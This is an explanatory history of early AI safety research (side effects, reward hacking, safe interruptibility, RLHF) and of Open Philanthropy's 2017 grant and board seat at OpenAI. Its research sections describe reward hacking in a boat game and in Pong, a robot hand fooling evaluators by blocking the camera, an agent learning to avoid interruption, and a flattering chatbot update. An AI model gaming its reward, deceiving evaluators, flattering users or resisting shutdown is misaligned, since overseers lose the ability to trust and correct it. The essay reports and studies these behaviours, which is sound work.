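None of OpenAI's first staff worked mainly on safety, but one of them, John Schulman, soon helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which described five ways a machine learning system might cause an accident. In the same month, researchers from DeepMind and FHI presented a method for interrupting a learning machine without teaching it to avoid interruption. A year later OpenAI and DeepMind, which had been bidding for the same staff, jointly trained machines to do what people preferred. In all three papers, researchers turned a worry that people outside the labs had stated in general terms into something they could test on a computer or prove.

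### Why Amodei wrote about a cleaning robot

Three of the six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain. Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. They thanked Google Brain for encouraging them to publish. Christiano's FLI grant supported him, and he did a smaller part of his work as a contractor for OpenAI and Theiss Research.

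The authors were also closer to the AI risk community than one would guess from their employers. Karnofsky (2016), in a post also called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described four of the six as friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy, two of its advisers, Amodei and Steinhardt, had gone with him in 2013 to discuss MIRI's strategy with MIRI's staff.

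Amodei knew the community's arguments well but was dissatisfied with them. In a podcast interview with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, he said that safety researchers discussed AGI in very abstract terms, with hidden assumptions and little that anyone could act on. Machine learning researchers thought AI safety was about machines rising up against their creators, or feared that discussing it would encourage that idea.

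His own experience had given him a more ordinary reason to worry. He had built speech recognition systems that transcribed American speakers almost perfectly but failed badly on other accents. A Google photo program had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Most of the people in its training photos were white, and the program gave no warning that its labels for other people might be unreliable.

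Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind, but the system built for it behaves in harmful and unexpected ways. They sort accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have given the system the wrong objective, or the right one in a form that is impractical to check often. Or the objective may be right, but the system does harm because it has learned too little or learned from the wrong data. They illustrate these problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

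### The five problems and their older versions

If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across the room and a vase stands in the way, it will probably knock the vase over, because breaking it doesn't affect the reward. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but can't list everything else the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues call this the problem of negative side effects. Stuart Russell's point about the variables that people leave out of a superintelligent machine's objective is the same, applied here to a robot in an office. Amodei and colleagues also credit Stuart Armstrong of FHI, who had written about "reduced impact" in 2012.

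Penalising the robot for any change to the room would give it a reason to stop people from changing the room too. A better rule penalises only differences from how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This rule still needs care, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

The robot may also find a way to earn its reward without doing the job, which the paper calls reward hacking. If it earns more when it sees fewer messes, it can switch off its camera or cover the mess with something opaque. If the designer rewards it for using bleach, because cleaning normally takes a lot of bleach, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. The vacuum cleaner in the research priorities paper had the same fault. Earlier writers, including Daniel Dewey of FHI, had studied an extreme version called wireheading, in which a machine takes control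 of its own reward signal.

Amodei soon had a real example of reward hacking, which he described to Wiblin. In a boat-racing game, OpenAI's program earned points for hitting targets along the course. It found a small lagoon full of targets and circled there, collecting points, without finishing the race. The case shows that reward hacking does not require a very intelligent machine.

The third problem, scalable oversight, is how to supervise a system when good supervision takes too much time. The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a phone that someone has dropped. It could ask the owner about every object, but answering would take too much of the owner's time. This problem motivated Christiano's FLI project, and Amodei and colleagues acknowledge drawing heavily on one of his informal essays. They suggest giving the robot its true reward on only a small share of its attempts,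 so that it has to learn to predict the rest. For example, the true reward might come from a detailed inspection of the office once a month. The robot could learn that the owner's answer to "is the room clean?" usually predicts the result of the inspection, and that visible dirt usually predicts the owner's answer.

The last two problems owe less to the AI risk community. Safe exploration means trying new things without doing serious damage. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, for example, but should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Distributional shift is a change between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which it works. A robot trained in a factory might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash a pet because it had never seen one before. Engineers and statisticians had worked on both problems for years, and Amodei and colleagues call safe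 exploration arguably the most studied of the five. Some versions are more alarming, such as an AGI that learns in a simulation and then meets the real world for the first time, but researchers did not have to believe in AGI to care about either problem.

### What the change of language gained and lost

Amodei and colleagues mention superintelligence only briefly. They argue that accidents can be discussed productively without "extreme scenarios", which can lead to speculation. They cite FHI and MIRI, but add that neither had done much on modern machine learning. Olah (2016) was blunter. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, he called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

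Amodei's focus on existing and near-term systems suited AI researchers. In *Transcript*, an interview with Amodei for FLI, Conn (2016) recalled watching four White House meetings on AI that summer, where researchers insisted on talking only about the short term but then described their own difficulties with control and transparency. Amodei said he had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but wanted to study systems that existed or soon would. He hoped the same basic problem would appear in weak and powerful systems, so that researchers could start on the weak ones and update their methods as AI improved.

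Amodei accepted that this might fail, because future systems could be so different that the early work turned out to be ordinary machine learning with no bearing on safety. He told Wiblin he would be happy with that outcome, since it would mean that useful safety work had been impossible until later. But that does not follow, because theory might make progress on some dangers that have no small version to experiment on, and Amodei thought that powerful systems would almost certainly have problems of their own. If the best researchers all choose problems they can test, they may neglect the ones that matter most.

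Researchers were still using the categories in 2024. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains safety with the cleaning robot, but also describes a later, broader list of problems that includes monitoring AI systems and the safety of the institutions around them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five definitions with real cases and looks for difficulties that such frameworks miss.

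### Interrupting a robot without teaching it to hide

Amodei and colleagues mention the off switch only in passing, outside their five problems, and point to other people's work on it. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong took it up directly in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. Orseau worked at DeepMind, and Google paid him. Armstrong worked at FHI and was also a MIRI research associate, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2016). Pickles reports in *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer* that Armstrong's fellowship at FHI was named after Alexander Tamas. Tamas presumably funded it, since *Safely Interruptible Agents* thanks him first.

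"Safely Interruptible Agents" begins with a robot in a warehouse. The robot can stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go out and carry a box in, for a reward of 1. Carrying matters more, so the designer wants the robot to go out. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it gets no reward. If each trip counts as one job, the average reward for going out falls from 1 to 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay inside.

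The designer chose the right rewards, and the person interrupted the robot only to keep it dry. But the robot treated the interruptions as part of the task, so it learned something neither of them intended. A more capable machine with the same flaw might learn to disable the button that stops it.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. When someone presses the button, the robot stops following its learned policy and follows another, such as "go back inside". An agent is safely interruptible if these episodes leave no lasting bias. More exactly, its learned policy must come to do as well as the best policy for a world in which no interruption will ever happen again. This must hold for any rule about when to interrupt the agent, and for anything the operator makes it do during an interruption.

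The definition requires the button to fail sometimes at first, because constant interruptions could stop an agent from exploring enough to learn its task. The chance that the button works must then rise towards certainty over time. In one of their proofs, this chance is 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1) after *t* steps. With natural logarithms, the button would still fail about 7 per cent of the time after a million steps, which is too often for a robot in a warehouse.

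Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table *Q* with an estimate of how much reward each action will lead to in each situation. After every step, both move the old estimate towards a new target:

Q-learning: *r* + γ × (the value of the best action available next)

Sarsa: *r* + γ × (the value of the action the agent actually takes next)

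Here *r* is the reward just received, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If we ignore γ, the best action once the robot steps outside is to carry a box, which is worth 1. Q-learning uses that 1 even if it starts to rain and a person sends the robot back in, so going out keeps its value. Sarsa uses the value of what actually happens, which is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so its estimate settles at 0.5 and the robot stays in to sort boxes.

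Orseau and Armstrong prove that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. When someone interrupts the robot, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the person imposed. They also prove a weaker form of the result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though it is too powerful for any real computer to run. They offer this result as a counterexample to the argument, which they cite from Bostrom and others, that a superintelligent machine may resist shutdown.

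Orseau and Armstrong's result is a narrow counterexample. It shows that a very capable agent need not resist interruption, but not that the agents companies build will comply. The proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa assume a small, simple world in which the agent can try everything infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong also did not know whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without a table of values, could easily be made safely interruptible. OpenAI and DeepMind used such methods in their joint paper a year later.

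The origin of the question is clearer here than in *Concrete Problems*. Armstrong had published a report at FHI in 2010 on making a machine indifferent to a change in its goals, then developed the idea with Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI in a 2015 paper on corrigibility. Orseau and Armstrong cite that work as the first attempt at their problem, and they moved the problem from abstract utility functions to algorithms already familiar in machine learning.

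### Learning a goal from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed scalable oversight. Christiano and Amodei were by then at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind. Tom Brown, the remaining author, gave no employer in the first version and appears under Google Brain in the published one. OpenAI and DeepMind supported the work. Amodei told Wiblin in July 2017 that OpenAI's main donors were Musk, Altman and Dustin Moskovitz, so money from the AI risk community was helping to pay for OpenAI's share.

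The starting point is that people can often recognise good behaviour without being able to define it. Few people could write a formula for a backflip, but almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. The method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. A program, at first acting at random, tries things out in a game or a simulated robot.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call it a tie or decline to compare them.
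3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving every moment of behaviour a score. The program then trains to earn a high score, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

To learn from choices, the reward model needs a rule that connects scores with preferences. Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the total scores it gives to the two clips. The chance that the person prefers the first is

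P(first preferred) = e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

If the first clip scores 2 and the second scores 1, the predicted chance that the person chooses the first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 per cent. Only the difference between the scores matters, so 12 and 11 would give the same answer. Chess ratings likewise convert a gap in points into a chance of winning. The model's scores change little if the person does choose the first clip, and more if the person chooses the second, because the prediction was further off. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which lowers the 73 per cent to about 71 and keeps a mistaken answer from changing the scores too much.

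"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) trained three reward models and mostly asked people to compare pairs of clips on which the three disagreed. This was meant to save human effort, but on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. It practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). A reward formula that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less graceful backflip. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons.

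The team also tested the method on tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the program. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training with the real score. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The program did better than ordinary training at Enduro, a driving game, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. It never got past the first level of Qbert. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, while the computing cost $25. A person had to review about 0.1 per cent of the program's behaviour, according to *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017).

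Two failures were at least as informative. When people stopped giving feedback early, a program playing Pong learned to hit the ball back and forth forever without trying to score. The reward model wrongly rated this behaviour highly, so this was another case of reward hacking, this time against a learned reward. In a separate task, a robot hand that was supposed to pick up an object learned to fool the evaluators by moving between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping it. OpenAI's researchers fixed this by drawing lines on the scene that made depth easier to judge, but they could do so only because they had noticed the trick.

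### From backflips to chatbots

OpenAI later applied the same method to language models, with people comparing two written answers instead of two clips. The method, which came from safety research, became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI used it in training ChatGPT, the highly successful chatbot it released in late 2022.

Some people in the AI risk community regretted this. In early 2023 Christiano defended his work in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. His main critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic also argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, which sped up AI as much as $10 billion of investment would have. Christiano replied that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF. He added that the underlying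 models had improved a great deal and that the public would soon have noticed anyway. He guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while his critic guessed eight to sixteen.

The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which he considered commercially unviable because it had behaved so badly towards users. An outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, RLHF mattered more commercially than Christiano allowed, and it also made chatbots better behaved, which was its original purpose. A chatbot that doesn't abuse people is easier to sell, so it is hard to get RLHF's safety benefit without its commercial effect.

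The doubts about RLHF in 2025 and 2026 stem from the problem seen with the robot hand, which is that the method rewards what looks good to the person judging. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily; the company had added a reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. By 2026 AI systems were doing programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and nobody can judge that at a glance. RLHF is still useful for getting a model to follow ordinary instructions and refuse obviously harmful ones. It is much less effective against a system that can produce convincing work with hidden faults, which is the case that worried Bostrom's readers most.

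### Whether the labs would have done this work anyway

Of the three papers, *Safely Interruptible Agents* probably depended most on the outside community. Armstrong had been working on the problem for six years, with support from FHI and later MIRI, while DeepMind, whose programs played Atari games, had no commercial reason to study it. Orseau already studied the theory of AGI and had written in 2011 about machines that corrupt their own rewards, so he might have come to the problem on his own, but he would have had to formulate it himself as well as solve it.

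*Concrete Problems* drew only partly on the AI risk community's ideas. Amodei's trouble with speech recognition could have led him to distributional shift even if he had never heard of Yudkowsky. But for the problems about wrong objectives, on which Amodei and colleagues say machine learning researchers had done less, they relied on Armstrong, Dewey and Christiano. Without the AI risk community, Google might well have published a paper on unreliable classifiers, with little about machines that cheat or break things while pursuing a goal.

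The community did not invent the technique in the 2017 paper. Christiano and his colleagues say they followed the same basic approach as a French group had in 2012, and they cite a long line of similar work. They made it efficient enough to use with deep learning. Any company that wanted to train AI for tasks without a score had a reason to do that eventually. Christiano argued in 2023 that Schulman's team would have built RLHF or something as good for ChatGPT anyway. His critic objected that Schulman cared about safety too, so his case didn't show what a lab without such people would have done. The objection was fair, because by the critic's account the only other leading lab with its own RLHF system at the time was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

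In 2017, at least, the work depended heavily on a few people. OpenAI had a staff of about 55, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person about to start. Amodei told Wiblin that most of his colleagues thought safety worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet. Some saw the preferences paper as proof that useful work was possible, while others thought it was good machine learning but did not see the connection with AGI. If Amodei and Christiano had worked elsewhere, OpenAI would probably not have started this work until it had a product that needed human feedback, perhaps three or four years later.

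*Concrete Problems* in turn influenced Open Philanthropy, which had spent years trying to find out whether there was any practical research to pay for. When the paper appeared, Karnofsky recommended it as a guide to the kind of work his organisation would be most excited to fund.

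## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI and its board seat

Nine months after *Concrete Problems* appeared, Holden Karnofsky joined the board of OpenAI, where three of the paper's six authors then worked. Open Philanthropy, which he ran, was giving the lab $30 million. Tallinn had earlier sat on DeepMind's board, but as a small investor. Karnofsky's role was to look after safety and governance, so his seat is a good test of whether an outside funder could steer a lab from its board.

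### The terms

Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote on its website that it would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years as general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. Karnofsky would become a director and, with one other director whom Open Philanthropy did not name, oversee the lab's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. He would encourage alignment research where he saw promising work, press for close study of the policy problems that advanced AI might raise, and support high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to connect OpenAI with outside groups such as FHI.

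OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a general grant and a partnership instead. Safety research alone could hardly have used $10 million a year. That sum would have paid for about 33 researchers at the roughly $300,000 a year OpenAI had been offering new hires, and four months after the grant the lab's safety team was only about to grow to three. A smaller grant restricted to safety might have enlarged that team, and anyone could have checked the result. Open Philanthropy preferred to have a say in what the whole lab did, even though this meant giving up control over how its grant was spent.

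When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were also its technical advisers, and that Karnofsky lived in the same house as both men and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, later recalled that Daniela had lured Karnofsky to San Francisco for his first meeting with Moskovitz.

Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI to be one of the two labs that best fitted its criteria, and at least two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. It also talked to other labs and to safety organisations before deciding on the grant.

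### The published argument

Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership more than on what the money would pay for. Its reasoning went roughly like this:

1. A few organisations in industry are openly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. They are also advancing the field and employ some of its best researchers. OpenAI and DeepMind fit this description best, and Vicarious might too.
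2. Such organisations will probably be essential to safety. They can give safety researchers a good place to work, make the subject respectable, and shape policy discussions if transformative AI seems close.
3. Working closely with one of them is therefore among the best ways to get more safety research done, both inside the lab and elsewhere.
4. AI risk matters most if transformative AI comes early, within 20 years or sooner. In that case OpenAI will probably have far more influence than groups that work only on reducing risk.
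5. Nobody can plan well for events more than ten years away. A relationship with a leading lab will be useful in many different futures, whereas a particular line of research may turn out to be useful in only one.
6. OpenAI is a suitable partner because its leaders share Open Philanthropy's values but start from different assumptions, and the two organisations are in the same city.

Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had held different assumptions about openness. When it launched, OpenAI emphasized distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy disagreed with that emphasis, and it listed Scott Alexander's essay against the idea among its sources. By 2017, Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear disagreement, because OpenAI had since published material that allowed for keeping some breakthroughs secure.

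The fourth premise has held up very well. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than six years after the grant and became one of the most influential companies in the world. The third is harder to accept, because it equates closeness to a lab with influence over it. Open Philanthropy did not explain what Karnofsky could do if OpenAI's leaders listened to him and then did something else. It also did not discuss whether $30 million might help OpenAI build dangerous systems sooner. It expected general support to be "likely beneficial on its own", which assumes that a stronger OpenAI would be good for the world.

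### The size of the grant

The grant was only 3 per cent of the $1 billion in commitments that OpenAI announced at its launch, but it was a much larger share of the lab's actual budget. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies total spending of around $30 million. A $10 million payment would have covered a third of that. Siviq, a site that publishes data from tax returns, lists the lab's 2018 revenue as just under $50 million, while OpenAI's audited accounts show about $30 million. Another $10 million payment would be a fifth of the first figure or a third of the second. Open Philanthropy's three payments came to $30 million in total, compared with $38 million from Musk.

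The grant was about twenty-five times what Open Philanthropy contributed to FLI's 2015 programme, and eight times the $3.75 million, also over three years, that it gave MIRI in October 2017. The comparison upset some of MIRI's supporters, because MIRI had been working on AI risk long before OpenAI existed.

Open Philanthropy had doubts about MIRI's research and gave the organization only $500,000 in 2016, partly because it could not judge the technical quality of the work. It became more optimistic after a well-regarded machine learning researcher praised MIRI's paper on logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical, but it now saw a better chance that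 the work would prove extremely valuable.

MIRI got more support relative to its budget than OpenAI did. Open Philanthropy meant its $1.25 million a year to cover about half of MIRI's budget, which implies a budget of roughly $2.5 million. Open Philanthropy preferred not to provide too much of any organisation's income, and it could give OpenAI a large sum without doing so. MIRI could not have absorbed $10 million a year without becoming a very different institute. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI from 2016 to 2020 add up to about $14.8 million, less than half of what it gave OpenAI.

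### The for-profit plan of 2017

Karnofsky had been a director for a few months when OpenAI's founders began planning to turn it into a business. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to expand the lab's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million for the hardware and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. He expected to need far more each year after that. The founders were soon discussing a for-profit company that would initially raise $200 million to $1 billion.

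Karnofsky was supposed to oversee governance questions like this one, but the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show the four founders bargaining mostly among themselves. On 13 September Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats, and later investors would probably get seats too. He did not mention Karnofsky or say what would happen to the non-profit's directors. If the research had moved to the new company on those terms, Open Philanthropy's seat might have become useless within a year.

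On 22 September, Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI who was also close to Musk, emailed him a summary of what Altman had told her that day. She wrote that Karnofsky "was irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered more money if OpenAI stayed a non-profit, but had not firmly committed. Altman had mentioned a figure of $100 million.

Musk heard about the offer third-hand, it may never have been firm, and the $100 million figure seems to have come from Altman. Still, the email is the clearest sign that Karnofsky used his position. He objected to a change that would have weakened the non-profit, and he had the backing of a rich funder.

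His objection probably did not stop the plan, because it had already collapsed in a dispute over control. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and they told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement either. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would not fund OpenAI again until they made a firm commitment to stay. The next morning Altman said he was enthusiastic about the non-profit, and by the time Zilis reported Karnofsky's offer, Brockman and Sutskever had also agreed to keep the non-profit. The offer may have made it easier to drop the plan by suggesting that donations could replace investment.

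Karnofsky did not receive the September emails. He may have said much more in board meetings or on his weekly visits, and lawyers in a dispute between Musk and Altman had little reason to collect what he wrote. But judging by the evidence that became public, it was Sutskever, Brockman and Altman who kept one man from controlling the lab.

### The sale of digital tokens

OpenAI still needed money, and by January 2018 its leaders were considering an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Zilis later described the idea as a way for people to buy computing power in advance. Altman told Musk on 21 January that he had spoken to some of the safety team and found "a lot of concerns" about the offering and its possible unintended effects. He planned to consult the whole staff the next day.

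Ten days later Musk refused to support the sale because he thought OpenAI and everyone associated with it would lose credibility. Brockman answered that the decision matched "the evolution of our own thinking". The safety team may have contributed to that evolution, but Musk's opposition would probably have been enough by itself to stop the sale. Altman did consult the safety researchers early, on a financial question well outside their own work. Two of them advised Open Philanthropy and lived with Karnofsky, so their influence would be hard to separate from his even with a full record.

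In the same reply, Brockman wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a non-profit and put more effort into safety, so that its safety work would not be a "fig leaf". Karnofsky had been arguing for much the same things. But Brockman had good reason to stress these points to Musk, a donor who feared AI and was threatening to leave. Brockman also thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. A board member experienced in AI safety should have challenged that forecast, and perhaps Karnofsky did.

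### A larger board and a new company

Musk left the board in February 2018, leaving Brockman, Sutskever, Altman and Karnofsky as its members, according to OpenAI (2018). OpenAI announced several new donors the same day, including Tallinn. Karnofsky now had one of four votes, his largest share at any point on the board.

Altman was already working on another way to raise money. In March he was considering letting four or five large companies invest, with their profits capped at fifty times what they put in. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm with capped returns a year later, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. The non-profit's board kept legal control of the new company, which was better for Karnofsky than Musk's 2017 proposal would have been. But OpenAI now had investors and a commercial partner whose wishes it could not easily ignore, and Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year had become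 a small part of its resources.

Karnofsky's share of the votes was also shrinking. John Loeber reconstructed the board's membership from tax filings and archived web pages in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. The filing for the end of 2019 lists eight directors, including Reid Hoffman, Adam D'Angelo of Quora, and Tasha McCauley. One director out of eight can ask questions, see documents and persuade the others, but cannot block a decision alone.

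The grant's three years ended in 2020, but Karnofsky stayed on the board until the autumn of 2021. He resigned citing a potential conflict of interest, because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a New York Times report that her brother Dario and other researchers had tried and failed to get the board to remove Altman before they left OpenAI. Karnofsky was probably still a director at the time. The family tie that had helped bring about the grant now made it almost impossible for him to be neutral in a dispute that was central to his role.

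Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in September 2021. Loeber infers that Karnofsky picked her to take over his seat, which Loeber describes as bought and paid for. Karnofsky may have recommended her, but a reader replied that the deal for the seat had lasted only three years and had long since expired, so Karnofsky could not have forced the other directors to accept her. This fits Karnofsky's statement that Open Philanthropy held the seat "for a few years". He and Toner may have briefly served together, since OpenAI did not remove him from its website until October or November.

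### The removal of Altman

Hoffman, Zilis and Will Hurd, a former congressman, left the board in the first seven months of 2023. The directors could not agree on replacements, so only six remained. On 17 November four of them, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever, removed Altman as chief executive and director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft and nearly all the staff objected. Altman was back within days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

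The vote suggests only a limited connection between the grant and Altman's removal, though people on both sides of the argument about the grant have treated the removal as its final result. Removing him took four of the six votes, so any one of the four directors could have stopped it by refusing. Even if Open Philanthropy had appointed both Toner and McCauley itself, they would still have needed two more directors. Toner's vote was decisive, but so was Sutskever's, and he owed nothing to Open Philanthropy. He testified in the 2026 trial that he had been thinking about his concerns over Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

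Loeber saw a conflict of interest because Toner and McCauley both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that he says was mostly funded by Open Philanthropy. He thought the removal would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. With one more director, the four who backed the removal would still have had a majority of seven, but with all three, they would have needed a fifth vote on a board of nine.

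Toner gave her first long public account in May 2024, accusing Altman of repeated dishonesty (Hetzner, 2024). She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If that is right, the directors who legally controlled OpenAI heard about its most important product when everyone else did. They could dismiss the chief executive, but they depended on him to tell them what was going on.

Some of the 2026 testimony points to the same weakness. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, told lawyers that Altman had said the legal department had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. She testified that this was not true, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. DW reported that Musk's lawyer, cross-examining Altman, confronted him with another former director's statement about a "toxic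 culture of lying". All this evidence supported Musk's case, and the jury never ruled on Altman's honesty. Most of it also concerns the years after Karnofsky left. Still, it suggests that a board seat was less useful than it looked in 2017, even for a diligent director.

Paul Christiano, one of the two advisers in the 2017 disclosures, joined the same non-profit board in September 2026 and sits on its Safety and Security Committee. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent in the next year and 15 per cent in the next three. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make that risk acceptable. OpenAI evidently still wanted someone with his views nine years after the $30 million grant, and his appointment did not require another one.

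### Whether the money bought approval

The blogger Ben Hoffman made the sharpest early criticism in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). Some people had called the seat cheap at 3 per cent of OpenAI's eventual endowment. Hoffman argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, OpenAI must have wanted something else in return, most obviously the approval of a respected funder of AI safety. He thought people later deciding where to work or donate would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and take that as an endorsement.

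Readers objected in the comments on his post. One, a friend of someone involved in the deal, asked why OpenAI would need anyone's endorsement when it had famous founders and could already hire the people it wanted. The commenter suggested that OpenAI might have given Karnofsky a seat for free, and that charging for it was a polite way to refuse other organisations. Another reader pointed out that having a billion dollars in pledges was not the same as having the money.

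The second reader turned out to be right that $30 million was a lot of money to OpenAI. Ben Hoffman's answer was that, in that case, Open Philanthropy was substantially enlarging a lab that he thought made AI more dangerous, which was worse than lending it a good name. A defender of the grant has to answer both the charge that it enlarged the lab and the charge that it improved the lab's reputation.

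Open Philanthropy's own reasoning gives some support to his first charge. It gave MIRI only $500,000 in 2016 partly because it thought a larger grant might signal a stronger endorsement than it intended. If people would read a grant to MIRI as an endorsement, they would surely read the OpenAI grant, which was sixty times as large, the same way. Open Philanthropy also wanted the partnership to make safety work at labs more legitimate and to improve the careers of people who did it. It could hardly do that without making OpenAI look like a good place for them to work.

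Whether this was harmful depends on what those people did at OpenAI. Some worked on safety, and others helped make its models more capable. Many would have gone there anyway, since OpenAI offered high pay, interesting research and colleagues they admired. Christiano seems to have had the problem in mind in 2026, when he wrote that his joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Open Philanthropy could easily have published a similar disclaimer in 2017, but instead it wrote that OpenAI's leadership appeared "highly value-aligned with us".

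### Whether it sped up the race

The most quoted defence against the second charge is an estimate by Moskovitz, whose money funded the grant, that OpenAI would have existed without it. In comments on an effective altruism forum, he wrote that he had reviewed some of the communications from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started at "effectively 0%". Without the grant, he thought, OpenAI would most likely have run short of cash earlier, and so would have raised its next round and created its for-profit company sooner. Alternatively, the first donors might have given more.

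Moskovitz and Karnofsky both had a stake in the answer, but the 0 per cent figure is almost certainly right, since OpenAI had launched fifteen months before the grant and had about 40 staff at the beginning of 2017. The figure doesn't settle the critics' question, which was whether the $30 million made OpenAI grow faster or let it avoid a worse deal with somebody else. Few of them believed that Open Philanthropy had created OpenAI.

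The emails give some support to Moskovitz's account of what would have happened without the grant. In 2016, Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. In September 2017, Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions of dollars in donations, and in January 2018 Brockman reported a "very large appetite for investments". With those prospects, OpenAI would probably have found $10 million a year elsewhere, though perhaps later and with more conditions.

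Moskovitz also hoped that the grant had slowed AI down by postponing the for-profit company, but this is less convincing. The founders were planning such a company four months after the grant, when two of the three instalments were presumably still to come. They wanted at least twenty times as much money as Open Philanthropy paid in a year. A quarrel over control stopped them in 2017. If the grant delayed the company at all, it was probably only by months.

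In the short run the money could have made a bigger difference. One instalment would have paid more than half the first-year cost of the cluster Sutskever wanted. One of Moskovitz's critics compared research at a lab like OpenAI to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a breakthrough. The $30 million grant would buy 30 draws, but the more money OpenAI could get elsewhere, the less the grant would speed it up. For a lab with no other money, the chance of at least one breakthrough would rise from zero to 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 per cent. For a lab that could already afford 100 draws, it would rise from 63 to 73 per cent.

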